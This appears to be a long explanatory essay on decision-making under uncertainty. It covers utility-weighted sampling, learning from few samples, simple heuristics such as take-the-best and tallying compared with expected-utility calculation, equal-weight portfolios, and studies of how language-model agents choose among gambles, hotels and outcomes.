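In the example, the loss has a weight of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 and the gain has a weight of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so the loss comes up in 10/10.99, or 91%, of draws. An agent that imagines a single outcome therefore refuses the action 91% of the time, compared with 1% under ordinary sampling. With three draws it refuses 98% of the time, compared with 3% under ordinary sampling.

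Each term in the top sum is +1 or −1, so the estimate is positive only when gains came up more often than losses. The agent can therefore judge an option by counting gains and losses, provided that the stakes have already influenced what it imagines.

The estimate itself can be far off. With one draw it is usually −1,000, more than a hundred times the true figure, and it approaches −9.01 only as the number of draws grows. Lieder and colleagues accept this bias because the estimates vary much less and the agent only needs to make the right choice. The bias does make the agent somewhat too cautious. If the probability of the loss were 0.0005, the action would be worth about +0.5 and the agent should take it, but a single utility-weighted draw would produce the loss a third of the time. Refusing that action loses only 0.5, however, much less than the 9.01 lost by taking the original one.

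Close decisions remain difficult. In the slow-service example, restarting gains 10 with probability 0.8 and loses 50 with probability 0.2, so data loss comes up in 10/18, or 56%, of draws. That is better than drawing it at its actual probability of 20%, but an agent that relied on one draw would still restart almost half the time.

When choosing between two actions, an agent should weight each state by how much the actions' outcomes differ in it. A state in which both actions turn out equally badly can't affect the choice, however bad the outcome is.

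Evidence from people gives the idea some support. Lieder and colleagues asked participants how many American adults had experienced each of a list of events in 2015, and how extreme each event was. The more extreme the event, the more people tended to overestimate its frequency (a rank correlation of 0.46). But most of the extreme events were also rare, and people may overestimate the frequency of anything rare. Christopher Madan and colleagues separated extremity from rarity in experiments where participants repeatedly chose between doors. Some doors paid either 40 points or nothing, with equal probability, and some lost either 40 points or nothing, also with equal probability. People recalled the extreme results more readily than the zeros and thought they had happened more often, although the two were equally frequent.

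The method also predicts choices between gambles fairly well. On 60 problems from a prediction competition, its mean squared error was 0.027, about a third of the 0.084 for cumulative prospect theory, a standard model of how people distort probabilities. The two best models did better, at about 0.012. Lieder and colleagues had to assume ten samples for these gambles, four for the doors, and two for another set of experiments. The results are consistent with people favouring extreme outcomes, but they don't show how many outcomes people imagine.

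### Learning the odds from a few tries

So far, the agent has known the probabilities but imagined only a few possible states. Often it has to learn the probabilities from past events, and a short record of those events has the same weakness as a few imagined states.

*Decisions from experience* (Hertwig and Pleskac, 2010) reviews experiments in which people could draw from two decks as often as they liked before choosing one to play for money. People typically drew about seven times from each deck. They then chose as if they gave rare events too little weight, whereas people who read a description of the same odds tend to give them too much. In one experiment, participants did not see the rare event in 50.3% of trials.

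Small samples can also make people more likely to underestimate an event's probability than to overestimate it. In ten draws, an event with a probability of 0.1 occurs once on average, but it has a 0.35 probability of never occurring and a 0.26 probability of occurring more than once. The average estimate across many people is still correct.

Relying on a few samples does little harm for ordinary gambles. Hertwig and Pleskac simulated 1,000 random pairs of gambles and found that choosing the one with the higher sample average picked the better gamble about 60% of the time after one draw from each, and 81% after seven. Going from ten draws to twenty added only two percentage points.

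They also noticed that small samples make options look further apart than they are. For example, one deck pays 32 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, and another always pays 3, so their true averages are 3.2 and 3. Seven draws from the first deck will all be zeros 48% of the time, which makes it look worse by 3 when it is actually better by 0.2. Someone who stops sampling once the difference seems big enough will stop there, without having seen the rare payoff.

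People can give extreme events too much weight and still underweight rare ones, because they can't remember an event that hasn't happened. In the experiments with doors, the extreme results came up half the time, so people had seen them often. In Lieder and colleagues' account of how the weighting develops, each experience strengthens the link between an action and its outcome, and surprising outcomes strengthen it more. The links start at zero, so a disaster that hasn't happened yet gets no extra weight.

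Some language models underweight rare events even when they have the full record of past outcomes. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash make 100 choices between two options and showed them both options' outcomes after each choice. In one task, the first option always gave 0, and the second gave +1 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise, an average loss of 0.1 per choice. The models chose the second option in 74 to 90% of rounds, depending on the model and how it received the history, compared with 71% for people. Across four such tasks, the models chose the option that had done better in the previous round 78 to 91% of the time, compared with 67% for people, so they were close to deciding from a single past round.

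Those are small models from 2024, and later reasoning models do much better. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models either the odds of two gambles or a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 stayed close to the choice with the higher expected payoff in both cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did somewhat worse. Models without training in mathematical reasoning moved much further from that choice when they had only the list. The test was narrow, with only three basic pairs of gambles.

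A single outcome can still outweigh a long record in some newer models if they read about it as advice. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 models a log of 180 to 365 past runs for each of two tools, which clearly showed which tool was more reliable. The better tool then failed once by chance, and each model wrote a lesson from the failure. A fresh session of the same model read the lesson alongside the log and chose a tool for the next run. These sessions chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when they read an irrelevant note instead of the lesson.

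The effect was much smaller when the log included a statement that failures were independent. Without that statement, a failure could have meant that the better tool had just broken, so not all of these choices were clear mistakes. The effect was clear in six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but small or absent in five Claude and GPT-6 models. The rate fell to 3.1% when the lesson-writer received a neutral instruction that allowed it to write that no change was needed.

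### States the agent cannot imagine

Taking more samples brings an agent's choice closer to the one its beliefs imply, which helps only if those beliefs are roughly right. Suppose a model answers a two-choice question correctly 40% of the time. A majority vote of three answers is right 35% of the time, and a majority vote of a very large number is almost never right. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, find that such votes settle within a few dozen answers, after which further sampling uses more compute and can make the result worse.

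In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested two models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Taking the majority of 64 answers instead of a single answer made Qwen2.5-7B less likely to be right on 57% of the questions, and Llama-3-8B on 66%. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because the gains on other questions tended to be large. Both models are small and old, and the most common answer from a stronger model is wrong on fewer questions.

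However, two wrong answers to the same question are more likely to match when a model reasons before answering. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, and found this in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on a set of competition mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%. Reasoning also made errors much rarer, so voting did not become less useful overall. But if an agent suggests the same cause of a fault five times in a row, that is weaker evidence than five independent opinions would be.

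Both ordinary and utility-weighted sampling also assume that the true state is among those the agent can imagine. Suppose an agent puts the chance of losing 1,000 at 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 100. Ordinary sampling will hardly ever bring up the loss, but utility-weighted sampling will do so about once in every 11 draws, and the agent can then check its estimate. If the agent's beliefs leave out the loss entirely, its weight is 0 × 1,000 = 0, and the agent will not imagine it however many samples it draws.

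## When do simple rules match or beat expected-utility calculation?

If thinking takes no time or effort and an agent has the right probabilities and utilities, no rule can do better on average than maximising expected utility. The previous two sections gave reasons to consider less than everything, mostly to save time and effort. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues go further and argue that an agent that has to estimate probabilities and utilities from experience can make better choices by ignoring some of what it knows, even when using the extra information would take no more time or effort.

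*The bias bias* (Brighton and Gigerenzer, 2015) illustrates this with the problem retail managers face in judging which customers are still active. Wübben and Wangenheim used 40 weeks of transactions to fit a standard statistical model of how often customers buy and when they drop out. Over the next 40 weeks, the model correctly classified 75% of a clothing retailer's customers, 74% of an airline's and 77% of a music seller's. Experienced managers instead counted customers as inactive if they had bought nothing for a certain period, such as nine months. Their rule correctly classified 83%, 77% and 77% of the same three groups.

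### Take-the-best and tallying

The two most studied rules of this kind compare options on "cues", features that give some indication of which option is worth more. A cue's validity is how often it correctly identifies the option worth more when the two options differ on it.

Take-the-best works as follows:

1. Look at the cue with the highest validity.
2. If the options differ on it, stop and take the option it favours.
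3. If they don't differ, go to the cue with the next highest validity. If the cues run out, guess.

Tallying gives every cue one vote. The agent takes the option with more votes and guesses if there is a tie.

Suppose an agent has to say which of two houses is worth more:

| Cue | Validity | House D | House E | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming pool | 1 | No | Yes | E |
| Garage | 0.75 | Yes | No | D |
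| Three or more bedrooms | 0.625 | Yes | No | D |

Take-the-best stops at the swimming pool and picks E. Tallying picks D by two votes to one, because D wins on the garage and the bedrooms. The validities come from an artificial set of eight objects in Brighton and Gigerenzer's paper, one for each combination of three cues. The top cue adds 4 to an object's value, the next adds 2 and the last adds 1, so E is worth more than D, by 4 to 3. Take-the-best gets all 28 possible pairs right, and tallying gets 24 right on average. If the garage added 3 and the bedrooms 2, D would be worth more, by 5 to 4, and tallying would be right about these two houses.

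Both rules simplify how the agent evaluates its options, not how it finds them.

### Bias and variance

The explanation for why a crude rule can win comes from statistics. If an agent could learn from many different samples of past cases, its average squared error in prediction would split into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far the agent's average prediction would be from the truth. Variance is how much its predictions would change from one sample to another. Noise is the part that no method can predict.

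Suppose an agent has to predict how long a repair will take, and repairs average 12 minutes with a standard deviation of 6. A rule of thumb that always predicts 10 minutes has a bias of 2 and no variance, so it adds 2² = 4 to the expected squared error. The average of the last three repairs has no bias, but its variance adds 36/3 = 12. The rule of thumb predicts better until the agent has nine repairs to average, when the two methods tie because the variance has fallen to 36/9 = 4.

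Brighton and Gigerenzer tested take-the-best on pairs drawn from 83 German cities, predicting which city in each pair had the larger population. The nine cues were yes-or-no facts, such as whether a city had a university or a top football team. They compared the rule with logistic regression, decision trees, a neural network and two other standard methods, each learning from some of the cities and predicting the rest. Averaged over 5,000 random splits, take-the-best was the most accurate at nearly every sample size. However, the result comes from a single data set, the same one Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein used when they introduced the rule in 1996.

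A "greedy" version of take-the-best works out each cue's validity only from the pairs that earlier cues left undecided. It has exactly the same form as take-the-best and fits past cases better, but it predicted the cities less well, so having fewer numbers to estimate does not explain why take-the-best wins. The greedy version's later validities rest on fewer and fewer cases, so they vary more from sample to sample.

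The advantage can also reverse. In an artificial setting built like the eight houses, where each cue outweighs all the later ones together, take-the-best makes no mistakes once it knows the right order. But it learned from small samples more slowly than the greedy version because its variance was high in that setting.

### Dividing money equally

Investment is a hard test for calculation because the inputs are so difficult to estimate. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz showed how to choose the portfolio with the best balance of average return and risk. Dividing the money equally requires no estimates, but his method requires the expected return of every asset, how much each return varies, and how each pair of returns moves together. That is 350 numbers for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50.

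DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared dividing money equally among assets with 14 optimising models on seven sets of monthly returns. In their main tests, they used each model to choose a new portfolio every month from the previous 120 months of data. They measured return relative to risk (the Sharpe ratio), the risk-free return that an investor would find equally attractive, and the amount of trading. None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal division. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the basic Markowitz method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal division with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

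An earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), has an example that shows what goes wrong. Two assets both return 8% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20% and a correlation of 0.99, so the best portfolio is half of each. Suppose the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9% instead. The best weights are then in proportion to

- 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08 for the first asset
- 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91 for the second

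Dividing both by their sum, 0.17, gives weights of 635% and −535%. The investor borrows and sells more than five times their wealth in one asset to buy the other. The error of one percentage point makes this portfolio clearly worse than an equal split, because the average return is still 8% but the standard deviation is 26% instead of 20%.

The model that came closest to beating equal division in the draft minimised risk without allowing the investor to sell borrowed assets. It ignored expected returns, which are the hardest inputs to estimate. *Optimal Portfolio Size* (2025) points out that each additional asset adds more numbers to estimate, which makes results on new data worse, even though in theory an investor can only gain from having more assets available.

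Equal division has held up fairly well since. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the comparison on six of the data sets, with returns up to 2023. No strategy significantly beat equal division on every data set and measure, although more strategies beat it in at least one case than in the original study. In a set of US industries, the Markowitz portfolio had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.55 with hindsight, but 0.06 when the investor had to estimate it from the previous ten years of data, compared with 0.22 for equal division. In a set of 24 US stock portfolios, Markowitz did better, with 0.42 against 0.19 for equal division.

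Yuan and Zhou (2023), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, prove that dividing money equally among assets approaches the best possible portfolio as the number of assets grows, if a single common factor drives returns and the assets' other risks cancel out. They also find that combining equal division with an estimated portfolio beats equal division alone when there are few assets relative to the months of data, but not when there are many.

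### How few examples are enough?

Evidence from a wider range of problems is less favourable to the simple rules, although they still do well. Şimşek and Buckmann (2015), in *Learning From Small Samples*, tested them on 63 data sets from fields including biology, sport, medicine and economics. The task was always to pick the better of two objects, such as the more expensive of two diamonds. Each method learned from half of the objects and was tested on the other half:

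| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 74.7% |
| Decision trees | 74.6% |
| Take-the-best | 74.3% |
| Single best cue | 73.4% |
| Tallying | 72.5% |

With this much data, a rule that used only one cue was just 1.3 percentage points behind logistic regression. Tallying came last, but it generally did best when there were only a few comparisons to learn from.

The agent learns quickly because it only has to learn which way a cue points before using it. Suppose a cue is right with probability p when used correctly, and the agent learns its direction from one past comparison. The agent gets the direction right with probability p, so its accuracy on the next comparison is p² + (1 − p)², the same as for the agent in the previous section that imagines one state. This is at least about 83% of the maximum accuracy, p, and the ratio is lowest when p is about 0.71. With p =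 0.75, learning from three examples instead of one raises accuracy from 62.5% to 67%, against a maximum of 75%.

In a review of *Learning From Small Samples* published by the NIPS conference, one reviewer objected that logistic regression was a weak method to compare against. Şimşek and Buckmann replied with results for a support vector machine, a stronger method. Tallying beat it on average with seven or fewer examples but did worse with more, while take-the-best matched it or did slightly worse at most sample sizes. A follow-up, *Decision Heuristics for Comparison* (2017), used 56 data sets and added random forests, which combine many decision trees. On average, the simple rules were a few percentage points less accurate than the best method, though in many data sets they were the most accurate for at least some sample sizes.

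### Ignoring information or giving it less weight

The repair example has a better solution than either the rule of thumb or the average. The agent can combine them, giving a weight of 0.75 to the rule of thumb and 0.25 to the average of the last three repairs:

0.75² × 4 + 0.25² × 12 = 3

This adds less to the error than the rule of thumb (4) or the average (12). *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) makes a general version of this objection to Gigerenzer's claim. It argues that ignoring information is better only than giving it too much weight, and that the best policy is to use all of it with the right weight.

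Parpart and colleagues use Bayesian inference, in which an agent starts with a "prior", its beliefs before seeing the data, and updates it with the data. Suppose the agent scores options by adding up their cues, each multiplied by a weight. It knows which way each cue points and believes that the weights are probably small. Its prior for each weight is half of a bell curve, starting at zero, with width η. When η is large, the data determine the weights and the result is close to ordinary regression. As η shrinks towards zero, the data matter less and the average estimate of every weight approaches 0.8 × η, so all the cues count equally, as in tallying. They derive take-the-best in a similar way, from a prior that the cues don't contain overlapping information.

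They then tested priors of many strengths on 20 data sets that earlier studies had used to promote the simple rules. A prior of intermediate strength beat tallying on every data set, whether the agent had learned from 10, 20 or 115 comparisons. Even ordinary regression beat tallying when both methods were given the cues' directions in advance. This suggests that much of tallying's usual advantage comes from regression getting some directions wrong when it has few examples.

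I would not take this as showing that an agent should always do the fuller calculation.

The simulations show that a better prior strength exists, but an agent would have to choose it without seeing the test results. In the repair example, the right weights depend on how wrong the rule of thumb is, which the agent doesn't know.

### Small and large worlds

When Parpart and colleagues argue that more information always helps, they assume that the agent's prior matches the setting. It may match in what Savage called a small world, where the agent can list every possibility in advance, but in a large world the agent can't do this, so its prior will omit some possibilities. Gigerenzer and his colleagues recommend simple rules mainly for large worlds, where data are scarce and the causes of events are poorly understood.

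Even in a large world, a simple rule can do well only if it suits the problems the agent meets, because any two methods of prediction are equally accurate when averaged over all possible problems. Choosing a rule can also be harder than using it. With nine cues, there are 2⁹ × 9!, or about 186 million, ways to order them and decide which way each one points. Finding the combination that best fits a set of examples is an NP-complete problem, and nobody knows an efficient general method for solving such problems.

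An approximate cue order is usually good enough. On the German cities, the best order fits 75.8% of pairs, the greedy order 75.6%, the order used by take-the-best 74.2%, and a random order 70%. Knowing whether to use take-the-best, tallying or another rule in a given setting is harder. An agent that tries many rules on ten examples and keeps the most successful one may only be picking the luckiest, which brings back the variance that a simple rule is meant to avoid.

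### Deriving the rule from the setting

Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and their colleagues let an algorithm find the rule. They treat deciding as a series of small steps, and look for the policy that maximises

average payoff of the final choice − cost of all the steps taken

Krueger and colleagues used this method in the six-gamble experiment described earlier. Its 50 versions combined two stake levels, five prices for uncovering a payoff, and five levels of unevenness in the odds.

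Besides the satisficing strategy, the algorithm rediscovered take-the-best, which here means uncovering every gamble's payoff under the most likely outcome and picking the gamble with the highest one. It also found that in some versions the agent should uncover nearly everything and calculate expected payoffs. Another of its strategies, which was new to researchers, starts with payoffs under the most likely outcome, then checks the second most likely outcome for only the most promising gambles.

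Both people and the algorithm used take-the-best more when one outcome was much likelier than the others, because that outcome then largely determines which gamble has the highest expected payoff. If payoffs are independent and equally spread, an outcome with probability 0.85 accounts for 99% of the variance in the gambles' expected payoffs when the other three have probability 0.05 each, compared with 25% for any one outcome when all four are equally likely. People did worst when the outcomes were similarly likely. The algorithm mostly checked further payoffs for the promising gambles, while people often chose at random without looking at any payoffs, which the algorithm never did.

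This argument for simple rules differs from Gigerenzer's. The players knew the odds exactly, so they had no estimation error to avoid, and ignoring payoffs helped only because looking at them cost money. If looking had been free, the best strategy would have been to uncover every payoff.

### What favours a rule, and what favours a calculation

The most important factor is how much data the agent has relative to how many numbers it has to estimate. When Parpart and colleagues predicted which of two houses had sold for more, take-the-best beat regression after 20 comparisons and lost to it after 100. DeMiguel and colleagues' simulations suggest that optimising also works better when there are few assets and when the best portfolio is much better than an equal split. If the options are nearly equally good, even a perfect calculation improves the choice very little, and errors in the estimates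 can do a lot of harm.

Among the simple rules, take-the-best works well when one cue outweighs the rest, and tallying works well when the cues matter about equally or the agent has too few examples to rank them. Calculation works better when the odds are known, as in a casino game, or when the agent has plenty of relevant records and enough time to use them.

Calculation also has an advantage when some mistakes are worse than others. Şimşek and Buckmann's accuracy scores count every wrong choice the same, whether it loses a little or a lot. In the slow-service example, suppose the agent compares restarting with rolling back on three cues, which are the chance of a fix, speed and data safety. Restarting is likelier to fix the problem, but rolling back is safer for the data. If restarting is also quicker, tallying picks it by two cues to one. Take-the-best picks it too if the chance of a fix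 is the top cue. But restarting has an expected utility of −2, against 7 for rolling back.

More experience may not correct this. Restarts are safe four times in five, so a cue that warns against them will usually look wrong afterwards and have a low validity. Validity measures how often a cue was right, not how much the agent lost by ignoring it. A designer can fix this case by putting data safety first in the order, but only if they know beforehand that lost data is the outcome to worry about.

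## How well do language-model agents choose when every option is in front of them?

When the prompt lists every option, an agent can't fail to think of one, so a bad choice means it misjudged the options or never weighed them. Experiments with such prompts suggest that strong models choose well when the prompt also gives the goal and the odds. When the prompt leaves the goal open, stronger models are more consistent in their own choices but disagree with one another.

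### Tasks with a known best strategy

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues gave three standard psychological tasks to five models and 360 people (120 per task). The models were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026.

In the Iowa Gambling Task, the player draws 80 cards from four decks. Two decks pay more per card but have penalties that make them worse in the long run. All five models chose the better decks more often than people did, and all but GPT-4o came close to standard algorithms for this kind of problem. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, the player matches cards by a hidden rule that changes without notice. DeepSeek-R1 did as well as people, and the other four models did better, making most of their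 errors by sticking to the old rule after it had changed.

In the Cambridge Gambling Task, the player can work out the odds by looking at ten boxes, some red and some blue. The player guesses which colour of box hides a coin and bets 5, 25, 50, 75 or 95% of their score. The models almost always picked the more common colour, while people often didn't when the colours were split 6 to 4. The top scorers, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, bet about 90% whatever the odds. GPT-4o scored about as well as people, and Gemini, which usually bet less than 30%, scored worse than people.

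"Near-optimal" here means close to the highest expected score, which a player gets by betting 95% of the score every time. At odds of 6 to 4, this bet raises the score by 0.95 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 19% on average, so five such rounds multiply it by 2.4 on average. But the most likely result of five rounds is three wins and two losses, which leaves the player with 1.95³ × 0.05² = 1.9% of the original score. A player who values every doubling of the score equally should bet 25% at 6 to 4 and 75% at 9 to 1. People raised their bets as the odds improved, so some of them may have been maximising a different utility instead of playing badly.

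Li and colleagues also estimated how each player perceived the odds. All five models seemed to distort probabilities more than people did, treating likely events as more likely than they were and unlikely events as less likely. This does no harm when picking a colour, because an agent that mistakes 0.6 for 0.8 still picks the same one. It could matter a lot for a rare, large loss. In the earlier example of a 1% chance of losing 1,000, an agent that mistook the 1% for 0.05% would go ahead. But the estimate is based only on choices, so an agent that knew the odds exactly and always picked the more common colour could produce much the same estimate.

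Newer reasoning models come closer to maximising expected payoff. In Ge and colleagues' tests with pairs of gambles, their choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a perfect maximiser, compared with less than 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1. The conversational models' choices also changed with the order of the gambles and with whether the prompt described gains or losses.

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), players also chose their own goals. On each of 144 turns, they picked one of six potions and tried to work out its recipe. The 175 human participants gradually explored and learned to make different potions. Most of the five models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, either repeated one recipe that worked or seldom succeeded at all. Reasoning step by step helped only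 a little. Repeating a recipe isn't clearly a mistake, since nobody had asked the players to learn the others and an agent that only wanted successful potions would do the same.

### Booking a hotel

Users often leave their agent's goal partly open, for example by asking for a hotel room without saying how much a better one is worth to them. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 such choices, half between two hotels and half between three. The options came from 179 real New York hotels costing $45 to $1,650 a night, and each listing gave the price, stars, review score, neighbourhood and other features. Every model saw each choice twice, with the options in a different order, and answered with a single letter.

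Kireyev then fitted a logit choice model to each language model's answers. For two hotels, the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(c + V(A) − V(B)))

where V is a hotel's utility, mainly a weighted sum of its features, and c is any tendency to pick whichever hotel comes first. If c is 0 and V(A) is higher than V(B) by 1, the formula gives a 73% chance of choosing A. If it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. The fit finds the weights that best predict the model's choices.

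Five models mostly followed list position, whatever the options were. Llama 3.2 1B took the earlier-listed hotel 100% of the time, Mistral 7B 99.5%, Qwen3 0.6B 98.5%, and Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B 88.2% each. Making the answers more random didn't reveal usable preferences in any of them. From its choices alone, such a model looks like a satisficing agent with a threshold that every hotel passes, but it may not be comparing the hotels with any standard.

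The other 23 models responded to the hotels' features, though two of them barely reacted to price. Among the 21 that did, the weight on price ranged from 0.40 for Qwen3 30B-A3B to 7.02 for GPT-5.4. That range mixes two things. Doubling all of a model's weights makes its choices more consistent without changing which hotel it favours, so a large weight on price may only mean that the model chooses consistently. Dividing the weight on review score by the weight on price removes this effect. Kireyev converted the ratio into the number of dollars a model would pay for one more point of review score (out of ten) on a $250 room:

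| Model | Value of one review point |
|---|---|
| Gemma2 9B | $68 |
| GPT-5.4 | $107 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $222 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | $500 |
| Phi-4 Mini | $1,071 |

More capable models chose more consistently, with a correlation of 0.63 across the 18 models that had scores on a public capability index. But capability did not predict how much a model would pay for quality, and even models from the same family differed widely. On the same two-hotel tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. Models also preferred different hotel chains, and two models from the same company were no more alike in these preferences than two from different companies.

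The dollar values depend heavily on the prompt. When Kireyev asked for reasoning before the answer, Phi-4 Mini's value for a review point fell from $1,020 to $147. The ranking of the six models in this check stayed fairly stable across the four alternative prompts. In published studies of human bookers, the estimated value of a point ranges from $0 to about $61, which is lower than every model's value in the table, but Kireyev didn't give people the same tasks.

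These results don't identify the best agent, because the prompt doesn't include the user's preferences. An agent can book with perfect consistency and still choose the wrong option for its user every time. The latest model tested was GPT-5.4, so we don't know how the strongest models of late 2026 would trade price against quality.

### Fitting a utility function to everything

The weights in *PriceBench* amount to a small utility function for hotels. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to find one for a much wider range of outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They drew pairs from a list of 500 outcomes and asked 23 models which of the two they would prefer, repeating the question in both orders. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), choosing the numbers so that this formula matched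 the answers as closely as possible:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

The function Φ, from the bell curve, turns 0 into a probability of 50% and 1 into 84%.

The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues also fitted utilities to lotteries, and in larger models a lottery's utility was closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. But when asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, even the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility only a little over 60% of the time.

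All of those models date from 2024 or earlier, but the basic finding also holds in newer ones. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the fit on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, with outcomes about religions, countries, animals and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit.

One objection is that some models answer "A" to certain pairs whichever outcome is labelled A. Mazeika and colleagues reply that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to pick a letter, and show that averaging over both orders makes the utilities fit better. Their explanation is plausible for a model with clear preferences about most other pairs. But averaging would also make a model that never weighed the options look as if it had found them equal.

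Another objection is that one ranking plus random noise may not explain a model's choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this on seven open models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, and the noise is the same for every option, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than chance could explain, even when the wording and order of the question stayed fixed.

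Mazeika and colleagues' formula allows more noise for some outcomes than for others, so it can fit an A-over-C figure below 80%, but not one below 50%, which would complete a cycle. Chawla and colleagues found such a cycle when GPT-OSS 20B had to choose whom a runaway car should hit. It chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

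A language model may switch between several rankings, each consistent in itself. If it uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, it will pick A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking, though one was enough for some models and tasks. The extra rankings don't necessarily reflect different values. Cities have only one true order by population, yet the best fit to OLMo 3 7B's answers about city size used nearly five rankings.

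Models' numerical answers can also be inconsistent. If a model says that someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, it should also say that they would pay $10 to swap the clock for the lamp. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested judgements of this kind in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* and concluded that no single utility function can represent them faithfully.

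Buchanan and Foster (2026) help reconcile these results in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They gave 12 models choices between investments with stated returns and risks. The models ranked the investments consistently and rejected any that were clearly worse than another. But how strongly a model preferred one investment to another could change when an investment was moved in the list or a plainly worse third option was added. These shifts rarely change a choice unless the options are nearly equal, so a utility function can predict most choices while misjudging the strength of the preferences.

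### What a good fit shows

A good fit shows that one set of numbers predicts a model's choices, including those the researchers didn't use to find the numbers. This helps anyone who wants to predict what an agent will buy.

However, fitting a utility function to a model's answers to a single prompt shows almost nothing. A language model gives every possible next token i a score u(i) and picks one with probability proportional to e^(u(i)/τ), where τ controls randomness. Buchanan and Foster note that this is mathematically the same as treating the scores as utilities, adding random noise to them, and choosing the option with the highest total. Some utility function therefore always fits a one-token answer, even if the model ignores the options and simply favours the letter A. The test is whether the same utilities still fit when the options appear in other orders, combinations and wordings.

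Passing that test doesn't show how the model makes its choices. A utility function that adds up the cues can perfectly fit take-the-best's choices among the eight objects in the previous section, even though take-the-best never adds anything.

Mazeika and colleagues also looked inside the models. They trained simple linear formulas to predict an outcome's fitted utility from the model's internal activity, and in larger models this worked almost as well as fitting the utilities directly. The information is therefore present in the model, but it may not be what determines the choice. To show that a model computes expected utilities, researchers would also have to find it combining utilities with probabilities, and change its choice by altering one of them. (Some prompts make a model write out this calculation, as a later section describes.)

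Fitted utilities may also have little influence outside the questions they came from. Zhou and Ackerman told models that if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. Judges preferred the work done for one of the model's highly ranked outcomes 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since judges preferred the work they produced when urged to try hard 76.8% of the time. The outcomes still had some effect, as models tended to write worse when the sponsor would fund something harmful.

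### Different values or short-sighted planning?

When a task lasts several rounds, a prompt can list every action without listing all the consequences. An agent that looks only one step ahead may then seem to have values it doesn't have.

Suppose an agent fishes a lake for two rounds. It can take 6 fish in each round, or it can take 10 now, but then the lake dies in the next round and yields no more fish. Each fish is worth 1 and the death of the lake is worth −5. If the agent plans for both rounds, it takes 6 now, because 6 + 6 = 12 is more than 10 − 5 = 5. It takes 10 if it considers only the current round, where it compares 10 with 6.

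An observer who assumes that the agent plans perfectly and gives later rounds full weight must explain the catch of 10 by the agent's values. If the death of the lake is worth v to the agent, then 10 + v must be more than 12, so the observer concludes that the agent wants the lake to die. The observer could also make the opposite mistake and conclude that an agent cares about the lake when it doesn't, because an agent that plans ahead only to catch more fish also takes 6, for a total of 12 instead of 10.

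Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate values and planning limits together. Their model gives the agent weights for its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality between them and the environment. The probability that it takes action a is then

P(a) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P_full(a) + ω × P_one(a)] + ε/n

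where P_full is its chance of taking a when it plans to the end of the game, P_one is its chance when it looks one step ahead, ω is how often it does the latter, ε is how often it picks at random, and n is the number of actions. The model also allows for discounting of later rounds, inconsistent choices and a habit of repeating the last action.

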